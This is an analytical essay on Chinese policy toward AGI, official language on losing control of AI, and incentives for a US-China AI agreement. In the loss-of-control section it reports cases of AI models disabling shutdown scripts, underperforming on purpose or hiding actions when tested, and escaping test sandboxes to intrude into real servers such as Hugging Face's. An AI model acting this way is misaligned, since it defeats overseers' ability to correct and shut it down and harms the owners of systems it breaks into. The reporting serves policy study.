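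The sceptics are less convincing about the Politburo meeting of April 2023. Both Chan and ChinaTalk cite a later *People's Daily* article as evidence that the leaders meant general-purpose AI, because it contrasts general AI with systems that do only one kind of task. But the passage Chan quotes also says that general AI is "also known as strong AI" and can apply what it has learned to new problems in a human-like way, which is much closer to AGI than to a chatbot. According to ChinaTalk, the article also said that general AI was still at an early stage, so it isn't evidence that the leaders expected AGI soon.

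At the April 2025 study session, Xi called for China to gain the advantage in AI and build hardware and software that it controls. Johnson interprets this as a tacit endorsement of AGI. But Xi didn't use the term 通用人工智能 (AGI), although the Politburo had used it two years earlier. His speech is good evidence that he considers AI a strategic contest, but it doesn't show that he thinks the goal is AGI.

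The AI Plus plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation, according to a commentary in Huanqiu. It has milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035, which Johnson calls "AGI-linked targets". Chan, however, finds no direct reference to AGI in the policy and says that the timelines in Chinese policy documents are for AI adoption.

Local targets are similar. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市"十五五"人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the city's AI plan for 2026–2030, aims for more than 90 per cent adoption of AI devices, agents and similar products by 2030. It also sets a target of more than 250 billion yuan for the core industries of the "intelligent economy". Officials in Chongqing can miss either of these targets, but without a date for AGI they can't fall behind schedule on it.

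### One clause in the five-year plan

The National People's Congress, China's national legislature, passed the five-year plan on 12 March 2026. *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) mentions 通用人工智能 only once, at the end of a sentence encouraging work on multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI and groups of cooperating machines. The next sentence calls for general-purpose and industry-specific models to develop together.

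The Chinese term for AGI in this clause is new to the five-year plan, but it was already in the 2017 plan. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* nonetheless describes the clause as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that "exploring pathways" implies neither an early date nor confidence in any one method.

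Caixin Global's *The US-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026) argues that the two countries' approaches are starting to converge, with China working harder on basic breakthroughs and the United States on practical uses. That is probably true of research, but the plan's phrase about seizing the "commanding heights" refers to the use of AI in industry.

The plan gives no budget for AGI, but this is not strong evidence that the state isn't aiming for it. Although the plan has figures for some infrastructure, such as 500,000 advanced 5G base stations, its list of frontier research also gives no budget or completion date for fusion power or large quantum computers. However, the plan specifies next steps for fusion research, including experiments with burning plasma, and gives none for AGI.

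Two other passages suggest more ambition. One is in Euclera's English translation of the *15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030)*, which lists "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system" as an item of frontier research. The item is listed under brain science, separately from the AI entry, which covers chips, software, model design and data. "Build" is a stronger word than "explore", and the item supports Hannas and Chang's view that China's interest in general intelligence is partly an interest in the brain. But the plan doesn't specify how capable the system should be.

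The other passage tells officials to examine the case for building extremely large AI computing clusters (论证建设超大规模智算集群). The verb 论证 means they must first work out whether the clusters are justified, so the plan doesn't commit the state to building them. Building such clusters would remove one of the main practical obstacles to a state AGI project, but the clusters could equally well run AI services for hospitals and factories.

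MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that China has promised "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and quantum technology. But China's plan uses this phrase for a narrower list of industries, including computer chips, machine tools, basic software and advanced materials. AI depends on some of these, but the state is treating its reliance on foreign suppliers, rather than a race to AGI, as the emergency.

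At that month's meetings, the head of China's main economic planning agency cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan of output by 2030. That figure is expected output, so it isn't a budget either.

### Yu Xiaohui's account of fast progress

In his *Qiushi* article of May 2026, Yu, an official expert, describes very rapid progress without talking about AGI. He writes that AI has reached human or even superhuman levels in some fields. He says a few people supervising hundreds or thousands of AI agents can replace a team of dozens, which makes a "one-person enterprise" possible. He also reports that the price of running mainstream models has fallen by 99 per cent in three years.

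He also explains that bigger models still perform better, but each increase in size brings less improvement, so efficiency matters more. An official who accepted all this would have good reasons to prepare for job losses and help companies adopt AI, but no particular reason to prepare for one decisive breakthrough.

According to Chan, Yu's institution, CAICT, published a report in January 2026 that explicitly discusses AGI. Yu's article may differ because of its audience, since officials who read *Qiushi* have to carry out AI Plus, and few of them have to forecast AGI. The article doesn't show that Yu thinks AGI is impossible.

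### Why Beijing says so little

One explanation is that Chinese leaders don't believe AGI is near. Chan points to doubts in China about whether present methods can reach it, and Trivium suggests that Beijing may be reluctant to base national strategy on a disputed concept. Lu Chuanying, an international relations specialist at Tongji University, said at the 2026 Shanghai Forum that AGI timelines are generally too optimistic. Lu also warns, in *China-US AGI Development Should Not Be Framed as a Simple Binary Opposition* (2026), of long-term trouble if huge investments in chips bring no major breakthrough.

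Such doubts would explain why the five-year plan supports several approaches at once. They would not mean that the leadership rules out AGI, since the state has named a laboratory after it. The texts don't show whether Xi agrees with these experts or has any view on timelines.

A second explanation is that China lacks the chips for a race. ChinaTalk's believer says Chinese companies would build enormous clusters if they could get enough chips. The sceptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but spread them across many small clusters and left many underused. The sceptic's explanation is that nobody believed in AGI enough to bring the chips together.

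The chip shortage clearly affects companies, and Brookings says it is one reason Chinese labs work so hard on efficiency. The shortage explains government policy less well, because the 2017 plan gave 通用人工智能 only a passing mention five years before Washington restricted exports of advanced chips. When Washington later relaxed its rules on the H200, Beijing limited imports itself. Chinese leaders may still prefer not to announce a race they expect to lose, in which case their public statements would probably look much the same.

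A third possibility is that Beijing is hiding an AGI programme. Chan objects that the government uses the term openly, supports institutes with AGI in their names and lets company heads discuss it freely. A project on the scale of the American labs would also need vast amounts of electricity, hundreds of thousands of chips and many well-known engineers, all of which are hard to hide. A smaller military programme would be much easier to hide, and Chan's tests probably wouldn't detect it. The lack of any mention in public documents doesn't rule out such a programme, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

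The last explanation, that Beijing has a different idea of what matters, fits the record best. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet that benefits those who use it well, regardless of who invented it. AI Plus closely resembles Internet Plus, a 2015 policy for spreading the internet through the economy.

Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German think tank on China, says in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing considers AI unlike any other general-purpose technology. That fits Xi's language better than a comparison with electricity does, but Beijing could see AI as uniquely important and still judge success by how widely people use it.

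Yu offers another reason for patience. He writes that leading Chinese companies and research teams can often match or overtake competitors on key technologies within one or two model cycles, which he says now takes weeks. Yao Shunyu of Tencent similarly said at AGI-Next that Chinese teams can quickly copy a method once someone else has shown it works. If they are right, China can let American companies pay for the expensive experiments and then copy the successful ones. That could be a sensible policy even for a government that expected AGI by 2030.

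A strategy of catching up would fail if the leader could pull away. Once AI does most AI research, a lead of a few months could become much larger before anyone could copy the leader's advances, which is why some people in Washington believe that whoever gets AGI first will have a lasting advantage. Yu's confidence comes from a period when the leading companies still relied on human researchers. This is also one expert's view, published in a Party journal, and none of the national plans promises that China will always be able to catch up.

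ChinaTalk suggests watching for a change in what leaders say combined with a sudden concentration of resources. If the government approves the extremely large clusters, it will matter how many chips it puts in one place and whether it reserves them for training a few very advanced models. A network that rents out computing power to thousands of companies would continue AI Plus.

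## How has official language on losing control of AI changed since 2023?

Chinese officials called for human control of AI before ChatGPT existed. In September 2021 a government committee of experts published a code of ethics that asked everyone working on AI to ensure that it "always remains under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). Xi Jinping used the same phrase in July 2026. Over those five years, official writers began to describe what losing control might look like, at first as a future possibility. In November 2026 the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraint.

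### Xi takes up an old phrase

In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that China wants other governments to support. They include a "people-centered approach", "AI for good" and mutual respect (Li Yan, *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, 2026). The initiative also contains the phrase about human control, but only as one of several duties for developers, who should also make their models easier to explain and their data more accurate.

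In July 2024, the Central Committee's Third Plenum, which set economic and social policy for the following years, called for a system to supervise AI *anquan* (safety or security). The clause appears near others on food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity, so the leaders had begun to treat AI as a public hazard as well as an industry, but it is too short to show which hazards they meant. A month later, in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) judged that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but was still tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

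The national emergency plan of February 2025, issued jointly by the Party and the government, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. This is more useful than a statement of principle because officials have to prepare for the incidents the plan lists. But the term "AI security incident" could cover a rogue model, a data leak or a failure in a city's traffic system. Two months later, Xi told the Politburo to set up technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable".

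On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He posed four questions, beginning with how people will get along with machines once machines start to think. He then repeated his list from 2025, added laws to it and gave it a new ending, that AI should always remain under human control. This is stronger than the old ending, "controllable", which means only that people could control AI if they tried. The word "always" rules out even a temporary lapse. The new wording also makes control a task for governments, whereas the 2023 initiative left it to developers.

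Xi also asked governments to take seriously AI's "intrinsic" (内生) and "derivative" (衍生) risks. Both terms come from China's technical standards drafters, who have written about loss of control in much more detail than any leader has.

### Three editions of one framework

TC260, China's main cybersecurity standards committee, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The first edition says it can't be ruled out that a future AI will obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes this as the first time a Chinese AI safety framework explicitly set out such a scenario.

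The 2025 edition added a new first step to the scenario, in which AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, much larger than anyone expected, before gathering resources and copying itself. This makes the scenario harder to manage, because regulators who rely on gradual warning signs might not get any. The edition also adopted "preventing loss of control" as a governing principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, including AI "breaking loose".

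By September 2026, TC260 had real cases to cite, and its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes three in a box on unexpected behaviour. Some models refused to shut down, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script to continue their task. Some noticed they were in a test and did worse on purpose or hid what they had done. Others broke out of isolation to raise their test scores and intruded into real systems. The framework credits industry reports and names no company, but the last case matches what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July.

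The explanation of how control could be lost has also changed. The 2024 scenario included self-awareness, but the 2026 passage on disobedient models no longer requires a conscious machine. According to that passage, a model may break rules, seize permissions and deceive its testers in order to complete a task. The drafters classify such behaviour as an intrinsic risk, alongside made-up answers, and AI escaping human control altogether as a derivative risk. Xi's two words therefore cover both dangers, whether or not he had them in mind.

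According to the preface, AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend as models optimise and recursively improve themselves. The preface calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of this trend will outrun human prediction and control. The document also calls for research on shared international rules for catastrophic risks. Yet it makes promoting innovation the "first task", and its list of safety risks includes foreign export controls, such as an American ban on chip sales, alongside models that refuse to shut down.

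Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released") lists the China Institute of Cyberspace Studies, a data centre of the Cyberspace Administration, research institutes and companies among the bodies that worked on the framework. The framework is still only guidance, but Wen Yuheng (2026), who teaches law in Beijing, told state television in *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!") that regulators can use it to judge companies. Wen also said the new edition concentrates on agents because their online actions now affect the physical world.

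Regulators have begun to write more specific rules for AI agents. Reuters reported that joint guidelines issued in May 2026 list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The guidelines also tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and state that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

### The warning in *Qiushi*

The strongest language appeared on 16 November 2026 in issue 22 of *Qiushi*.

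"Qing Yuan" (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), makes three claims in one sentence, each less certain than the one before: the most advanced ("frontier") models already show signs of escaping human constraint (已有脱离人类约束的迹象), AI may develop goals that differ from what people expect during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), and there may even be major security risks that threaten human survival.

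How alarming this is depends partly on what 智能爆发 means. According to Thibodeau, some Chinese readers take it loosely as a "burst" of intelligence, which could just mean the present boom in AI. The usual Chinese translation of "intelligence explosion" is 智能爆炸, which Qing Yuan could have used to be unmistakable. But the rest of the article supports the stricter reading. In the preceding paragraph, Qing Yuan writes that advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution and that traditional assessments can't predict the limits of their abilities. The sentence also has no "if". Qing Yuan treats the explosion as the setting in which AI's goals might diverge, without arguing that it will happen.

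The extinction warning comes at the end of a paragraph about dangers that cross borders. The paragraph first lists faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems in several cities, and autonomous weapons that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing Yuan concludes that no country can handle such risks alone. The article is therefore mainly about global governance, and extinction is the gravest example in its argument for it.

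Thibodeau reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The earlier texts support this. The 2025 commentary had already mentioned human survival, but it appeared on a regulator's website, which ranks well below the Central Committee's own journal.

The article may represent only the journal's view. *Qiushi* normally prints a real contributor's post or institution but gives none for Qing Yuan, so the name is almost certainly a pen name, though not the journal's best-known one, Qiu Shi (秋石). But *Qiushi*'s editors would be very unlikely to print a warning about human extinction if they thought the leadership would object. The article is therefore good evidence that the warning is now acceptable at a high level in the Party, but weak evidence that it is policy.

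Qing Yuan's proposals are much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan wants countries to develop and share tools for finding AI risks, tracing software flaws and detecting fakes. They should also set red lines, which the article doesn't specify, and adopt Xi's system of monitoring and emergency response. Qing Yuan calls on rich countries to stop using national security as a pretext for export controls, and wants developing countries to get computing power and training. Cooperation would start with the least sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there.

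This is a reasonable way to begin talks between governments that distrust each other. But it is an odd response to models that are already escaping constraint, because years of cooperation on weather forecasts might do nothing to restrain them. The article doesn't call for slowing development or limiting the training of new models, and Beijing can fear losing control of AI without supporting either measure. It dismissed some American companies' warnings as "fearmongering" meant to hold China back, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026).

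### AI as a mere tool

Five months before the warning, *Hongqi Wengao*, a sister journal of *Qiushi*, published nearly the opposite view. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, the more we need what?"), Yang Jianlei (2026), a computer scientist at Beihang University, argues that AI is a new "tool of production" in the Marxist sense, with no independent consciousness, values or moral responsibility. He rejects the idea that it is "digital life" or an all-powerful black box, and warns that treating it as a kind of person could lead to strategic misjudgement.

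In July, *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a human tool"), published in *Qiushi* itself by "Wen Ping" (2026), another pen name, used almost the same sentence as the professor. Both say that however exquisite the algorithms and however vast the computing clusters, AI is still materialised labour and an extension of human intellect. Wen Ping added only a few words about complex models. The repetition suggests a stock formula that editors consider safe. Wen Ping worries that people will hand their judgement over to algorithms, but does not discuss algorithms taking it from them.

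The tool view and the November warning are partly compatible. A tool can be dangerous, and Yang himself wants monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But neither Yang nor Wen Ping allows for AI developing its own goals, at which point it would no longer be a tool in any useful sense. *Qiushi* printed both views within four months, which makes it less likely that the Party has settled on one.

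The *People's Daily* returned to milder language on 1 December. Zhang Hongshi (2026), in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speed up the building of a safe and controllable system for AI development"), quotes Xi's July speech at length and turns it into tasks for administrators. Zhang calls for special monitoring, auditable records and human backup for high-risk systems, and for regular emergency drills by government departments. Zhang mentions "systems going out of control" once, in a list of risks to public safety and ethics, and doesn't mention human survival.

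Zhang runs the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, a provincial institute, and signed the article, so it carries less weight than an editorial. Still, if Qing Yuan's sentence had been a new Party line, a provincial official writing about AI control two weeks later would have had good reason to repeat it, and Zhang repeated Xi's words instead. Two weeks is a short time for a phrase to spread, though, so a better test will be whether the sentence turns up in a leader's speech.

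### Which events changed the language?

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made AI a subject for the leadership, but it doesn't explain the official language on control very well, because the phrase about human control is older and the first detailed scenario came almost two years later. The statement that Chinese and Western scientists signed in Beijing in March 2024 is a closer match. It set red lines against AI copying itself and increasing its own power, and six months later TC260's drafters listed self-copying and power-seeking among the dangers. They may have taken these ideas from the scientists, or both groups may have taken them from the same Western writing on AI safety.

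DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025 came too late to influence either the Third Plenum or the first framework. The emergency plan appeared only a month later, and revising a national plan takes longer than that. The breakthrough probably raised Beijing's confidence more than its fears, although it also meant that a dangerous model could be Chinese. Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot, came close to being one in August 2026, when it bypassed a British AI Security Institute sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. Thorbecke also cites a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that warns of "untrustworthy" behaviour by agents.

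Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Li Yan, who works at a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, complains that Anthropic gave access to a select group of American and British users and excluded most countries. He concludes that China needs its own technology. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. Both men fear what Americans could do with AI that works as intended, so Mythos better explains why officials discuss cyberattacks than why they discuss loss of control.

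The intrusion into Hugging Face had the clearest effect. Zhong Yan (2026) explained it on *Qiushi*'s website on 24 July, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame for AI possibly going out of control?"). OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, its researchers relaxed the safety limits but gave the models no direct internet access. The models used a flaw to get out, identified Hugging Face as a possible source of material about the test, and found a way to control its servers remotely. Zhong Yan compares them to a student who climbs out of the exam room and searches the teacher's desk for the answers.

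Five days earlier, the same website had published a commentary on Xi's speech, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* ("Let the fine steed of AI run both fast and steadily"; *Qiushi* website commentator, 2026). It listed biased algorithms, information bubbles and misuse of data as the risks that had emerged, whereas Zhong Yan wrote that something people had long feared had finally happened, and that more and more people considered loss of control a real risk. The two pieces had different purposes, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the intrusion is the obvious reason for the change.

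The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems can't explain Xi's own words. It happened in mid-July and OpenAI admitted responsibility a few days later, but Xi spoke on 17 July, and his staff would have prepared the speech well before then. The intrusion did provide a concrete example for Xi's general demand. Framework 3.0 then included that example, which probably also prompted Qing Yuan's mention of "signs".

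The example was also convenient for Beijing because the models were American. Zhong Yan blames Washington for leaving AI to the market and paying too little attention to safety, and criticises Europe for regulating too much. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to analyse the attack after more restricted American models proved less useful, which supports the Chinese case for open models. An official commentary of the same length about Kimi K3, a Chinese model, would be stronger evidence of Beijing's sincerity.

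### Control by whom?

In 2025, Alex Colville, a researcher at China Media Project, questioned the suggestion by Sheehan and others that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging. He argued that the Chinese state means political security first when it talks about *anquan*. A set of sample questions for testing chatbots, written partly by a body that helped draft the official standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and public art as a possible form of extremism. Colville asked three approved Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two answered only with praise for the government's cultural policy, and the third recommended some programmes but also included praise.

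Colville's objection is strong where a text mentions only *anquan*, as the Third Plenum's decision does. It is much weaker for Framework 3.0's description of models disabling their shutdown scripts, which has nothing to do with censorship. Colville also wrote before the 2026 texts appeared.

Yet the phrase "human control" does not specify which humans would have control. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* ("Xi's great fear of AI"), argues that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party rule* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin sees AI as an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power. On 17 August the *People's Daily* gave much of its front page to Xi's concern that AI be "beneficial, safe and equitable". In a 2026 analysis for China Media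 Project, David Bandurski reads that page as a promise from above on which citizens have no say.

Beijing can hold both fears, since a party that wants to control everything has reason to fear AI that escapes human control. But before launching a chatbot, a Chinese company must register it with the Cyberspace Administration and pass tests on political content. Framework 3.0 doesn't similarly require companies to show that a model won't copy itself or resist being shut down. Until such tests are compulsory, China Media Project is right about Beijing's priorities, even if Beijing's fear of losing control of AI is genuine.

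### Danger without a date

None of these texts contains an official forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. The only date is in Zhong Yan's commentary, which quotes Elon Musk's prediction that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2030. Zhong Yan also quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks fears of an AI takeover come from projecting human behaviour onto machines.

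| Text | Rank | When could people lose control? |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Leadership, for foreign governments | No indication |
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Central Committee | No indication |
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Standards committee, not binding | In the future; can't be ruled out |
| Emergency plan, February 2025 | Party and government | No indication; officials must prepare for AI incidents |
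| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Standards committee, not binding | After a sudden leap, at an unknown time |
| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | Leader's speech | No indication; control must "always" hold |
| Zhong Yan, July 2026 | Commentary on a Party journal's website | A first case has happened |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Standards committee, not binding | Early cases have happened; AI is speeding itself up |
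| Qing Yuan, November 2026 | Pen name in a Party journal | Signs already; no date for the explosion |
| Zhang Hongshi, December 2026 | Signed newspaper article | No indication |

Official language now describes loss of control as a present danger rather than a future one, without anyone official saying that AGI is near. These positions are consistent, because a model doesn't need to match people at most intellectual tasks to break out of a test. Describing the danger this way also spares officials from taking sides on whether AGI is near, a question that divides China's scientists. Qing Yuan calls governing AI a long-term project, but also writes that it is "not in the distance" and has to happen now.

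## Does doubt about timelines make an agreement look less urgent?

Someone who thinks AGI is 40 years away has a reason to put off negotiating about it, but also has less reason to race towards it and so gives up less by accepting limits. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger among policymakers in Beijing. The evidence consists of arguments, game-theory models and a few hints from the events of 2026.

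### Why hurry over a distant danger?

Governments tend to care less about harm the further in the future it is. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a disaster in 40 years counts for about a seventh as much as the same disaster today. Few people would openly discount human survival this way, but a minister who has to choose between working on an AGI treaty and reducing unemployment this year may do so in practice.

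In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, the staged debate about whether China is racing, the "Believer" claims that anyone who doubts that AI will be truly transformative has no reason to worry about existential risk. This is too strong a claim about scientists, since Zeng Yi thinks AI that understands nothing could still cause human extinction. It is more plausible about governments weighing a treaty, because limits on training AI would slow companies immediately, while much of the benefit would come only if AGI arrived.

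Supporters of a treaty often assume that governments must believe in the risks before they will agree to one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a pact led by the United States and China, and predicts that other countries will join once they understand the risks better. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, supports this assumption with the history of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy told the United Nations that mankind must end war or war would end mankind, and reportedly put the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Governments with such fears accepted international inspections, which they might otherwise have considered expensive and intrusive.

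The nuclear example is good evidence that fear makes governments accept inspection, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of doubt over timelines, because the bombs already existed. A closer comparison would be a treaty against a weapon that half the experts thought was decades away.

Waiting until everyone is convinced is also risky. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that superintelligence may come soon and that some advances in AI would make reliable monitoring impossible. If a government waits for proof, it may no longer be possible to check whether countries are following an agreement. Doubters therefore have a reason to start work on inspection methods early, even if they aren't ready to accept limits.

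### Less to race for

The argument that doubt helps cooperation starts by questioning a belief held by many people in Washington, that whoever builds AGI first will gain a lasting advantage. Alvin Graylin calls this a false narrative in *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview. He says a machine with an IQ of a million would still have a very limited view of the world if it were stuck in a room watching game shows. It would need data, tools and experiments to discover anything new, and experiments take time.

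Graylin thinks China, apart from perhaps one or two labs, doesn't seem to believe that AGI is worth betting everything on. If he is right, Beijing would give up fairly little by agreeing to limits. The Wire China makes the related argument that the real race is between American companies, which use fear of Chinese AGI to justify it.

At a Washington event in the spring of 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why America's lead in AI hadn't done more to destabilise relations with China. He said that if he were Xi and had listened to what some American labs were saying, he would find that lead nearly intolerable. Rinehart (2025) answers in *China's AI Strategy* that Chinese policymakers care more about spreading AI through the economy than about AGI.

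That would explain Beijing's calm, but there are other possible explanations. Xi might take the labs seriously and have no good way of stopping them. He might also share Yu Xiaohui's confidence that Chinese teams can quickly catch up, however soon the Americans build AGI.

Doubt about how much a country would gain by reaching AGI first affects how urgent an agreement looks more than doubt about the date does, and people can have one doubt without the other. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI won't free nuclear powers from their fear of each other, because no government could rehearse a disarming first strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons around at random. His argument is a reason to expect a smaller gain from getting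 there first, whether AGI comes in 2029 or 2060.

### Promises that cost nothing

A government that considers AGI very unlikely can promise almost anything about it, so its promises are weak evidence of what it would do if AGI were close.

Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk's "Skeptic" cites this as a sign that China isn't racing, while its "Believer" dismisses it as diplomatic rhetoric. The statement alone can't settle the dispute, because Ding could easily have made it whether or not China was racing. MIRI lists Xi's Shanghai speech and a speech by Ding among promising signals on AI governance. They probably are promising, but they would be much stronger signals if China were already giving something up by showing restraint.

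One remedy is to ask for a substantial concession, such as letting inspectors into data centres, and another is to ask detailed questions. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), published in July, says that American officials can't simply take their Chinese counterparts' word that they are testing for a risk. But Sheehan thinks a long conversation often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought seriously about the risk and worked on safeguards. Such a conversation is evidence of what officials understand, and Sheehan doesn't claim that it also shows what they intend.

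Promises that require little sacrifice when they are made can still be useful, because governments may find it easier to accept rules before they know who would gain by breaking them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one of the treaties Finke reviews, limited the size and guns of warships that nobody had built yet. It slowed construction for years. Several members then broke the treaty, some only in spirit, and Japan gave notice that it was leaving. A government that doubts AGI is near might likewise comply with an AI treaty until the treaty began to restrict something it wanted to do.

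### Alarm or a sprint

Chinese leaders' doubt about timelines may not last, and scenario writers disagree about what those leaders would do if they stopped doubting. The best-known answer is in the chapter "Mid 2026: China Wakes Up" of *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

At that point in the story, China has about 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, and its best company, the fictional DeepCent, is six months behind the Americans. The General Secretary prefers factories to software and distrusts software companies. Hawks in the Party warn him that he can't ignore the race to AGI any longer. He gives in, starts to nationalise AI research and orders companies to share what they know. A huge new data centre goes up beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant, and more than 80 per cent of new chips go there. Some Party members discuss blockading or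 invading Taiwan. Chinese spies prepare to steal the leading American model, and in February 2027 they steal its successor.

In the chapter, the leader comes to believe in AGI and therefore races to build it. Nobody suggests that he might propose talks, although a country that is behind, short of chips and frightened would have good reasons to want everyone to slow down. This omission doesn't refute the scenario, which only describes what could happen. But readers who think belief in AGI naturally leads to a race are assuming that AGI is worth racing for, as well as accepting a forecast of when it will arrive.

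Mid-2026 has passed without any public sign of nationalisation. In May, Xi and Trump agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. A secret effort to pool research remains possible, and the scenario could still come true a year or two late.

The AI Futures Project has since written nearly the opposite story. In its "Plan A", which Gan (2026) examines in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause AI development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Leaders in both stories take advanced AI very seriously, but in Plan A they conclude that a race would be worse for them than an agreement.

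American officials and experts might split in a similar way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left. Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. The participants faced no real consequences, and Chinese officials may think differently, but the result suggests that a short deadline doesn't by itself make people choose diplomacy.

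Experts also disagree about whether fast progress is the bigger danger. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, worries more about a long period before AGI in which governments misjudge what their rivals have. She argues that a faster and more open race could be safer because everyone would have a clearer view of what the others have. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the problem because it makes companies and governments cut corners. Brundage has the better argument, because Kreps needs the race to be open as well as fast, and governments in a race have strong reasons to hide their progress.

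*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this worry furthest by modelling a "suicide region" in which countries race to AGI even though they expect to lose by it. For example, a country that expects to lose 5 points if it gets AGI first and 20 points if its rival does will try to be first, and a rival facing the same payoffs will do the same. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses probably won't work because they leave these payoffs unchanged. It also assumes that both countries are speeding towards AGI, which describes American companies much better than the Chinese government.

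### A simple model of the choice

A small calculation helps show why the same forecast can lead to either a treaty or a race. Its numbers are invented and its units are arbitrary.

Let *p* be the chance that AGI arrives while an agreement is in force. *D* is the expected harm the agreement would prevent if AGI came. *G* is the strategic gain a government would give up by signing, again if AGI came. *c* is the fixed cost of taking part, such as paying inspectors, which the government bears in any case. The government signs if

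*p*(*D* − *G*) > *c*

| Proposal | *D* | *G* | *c* | When is it worth signing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training, moderate prize | 50 | 30 | 4 | When *p* is above 0.2 |
| Limits on training, large prize | 50 | 60 | 4 | Never |
| Incident hotline | 2 | 0 | 0.05 | When *p* is above 0.025 |

With a moderate prize, doubt about timelines can prevent an agreement. By signing, the government gains 20*p*, where *p* is the chance of AGI, and gives up 4. If the chance is 10 per cent, it gains only 2, so it refuses. At 50 per cent it gains 10, so it signs.

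When the prize is large, *D* − *G* is −10. The government loses 5 by signing if the chance of AGI is 10 per cent, and 9 if it is 50 per cent. Evidence that AGI is near therefore strengthens the case for racing. An American scientist who persuaded a Chinese minister that AGI would arrive by 2029 would help an agreement in the first case but hurt its prospects in the second.

Expecting AGI soon makes a government's view of the dangers and rewards more pressing, but it doesn't determine that view. A diplomat who knows only that Beijing expects AGI late can guess that Beijing feels little pressure, but not what Beijing would do if it came to expect AGI sooner.

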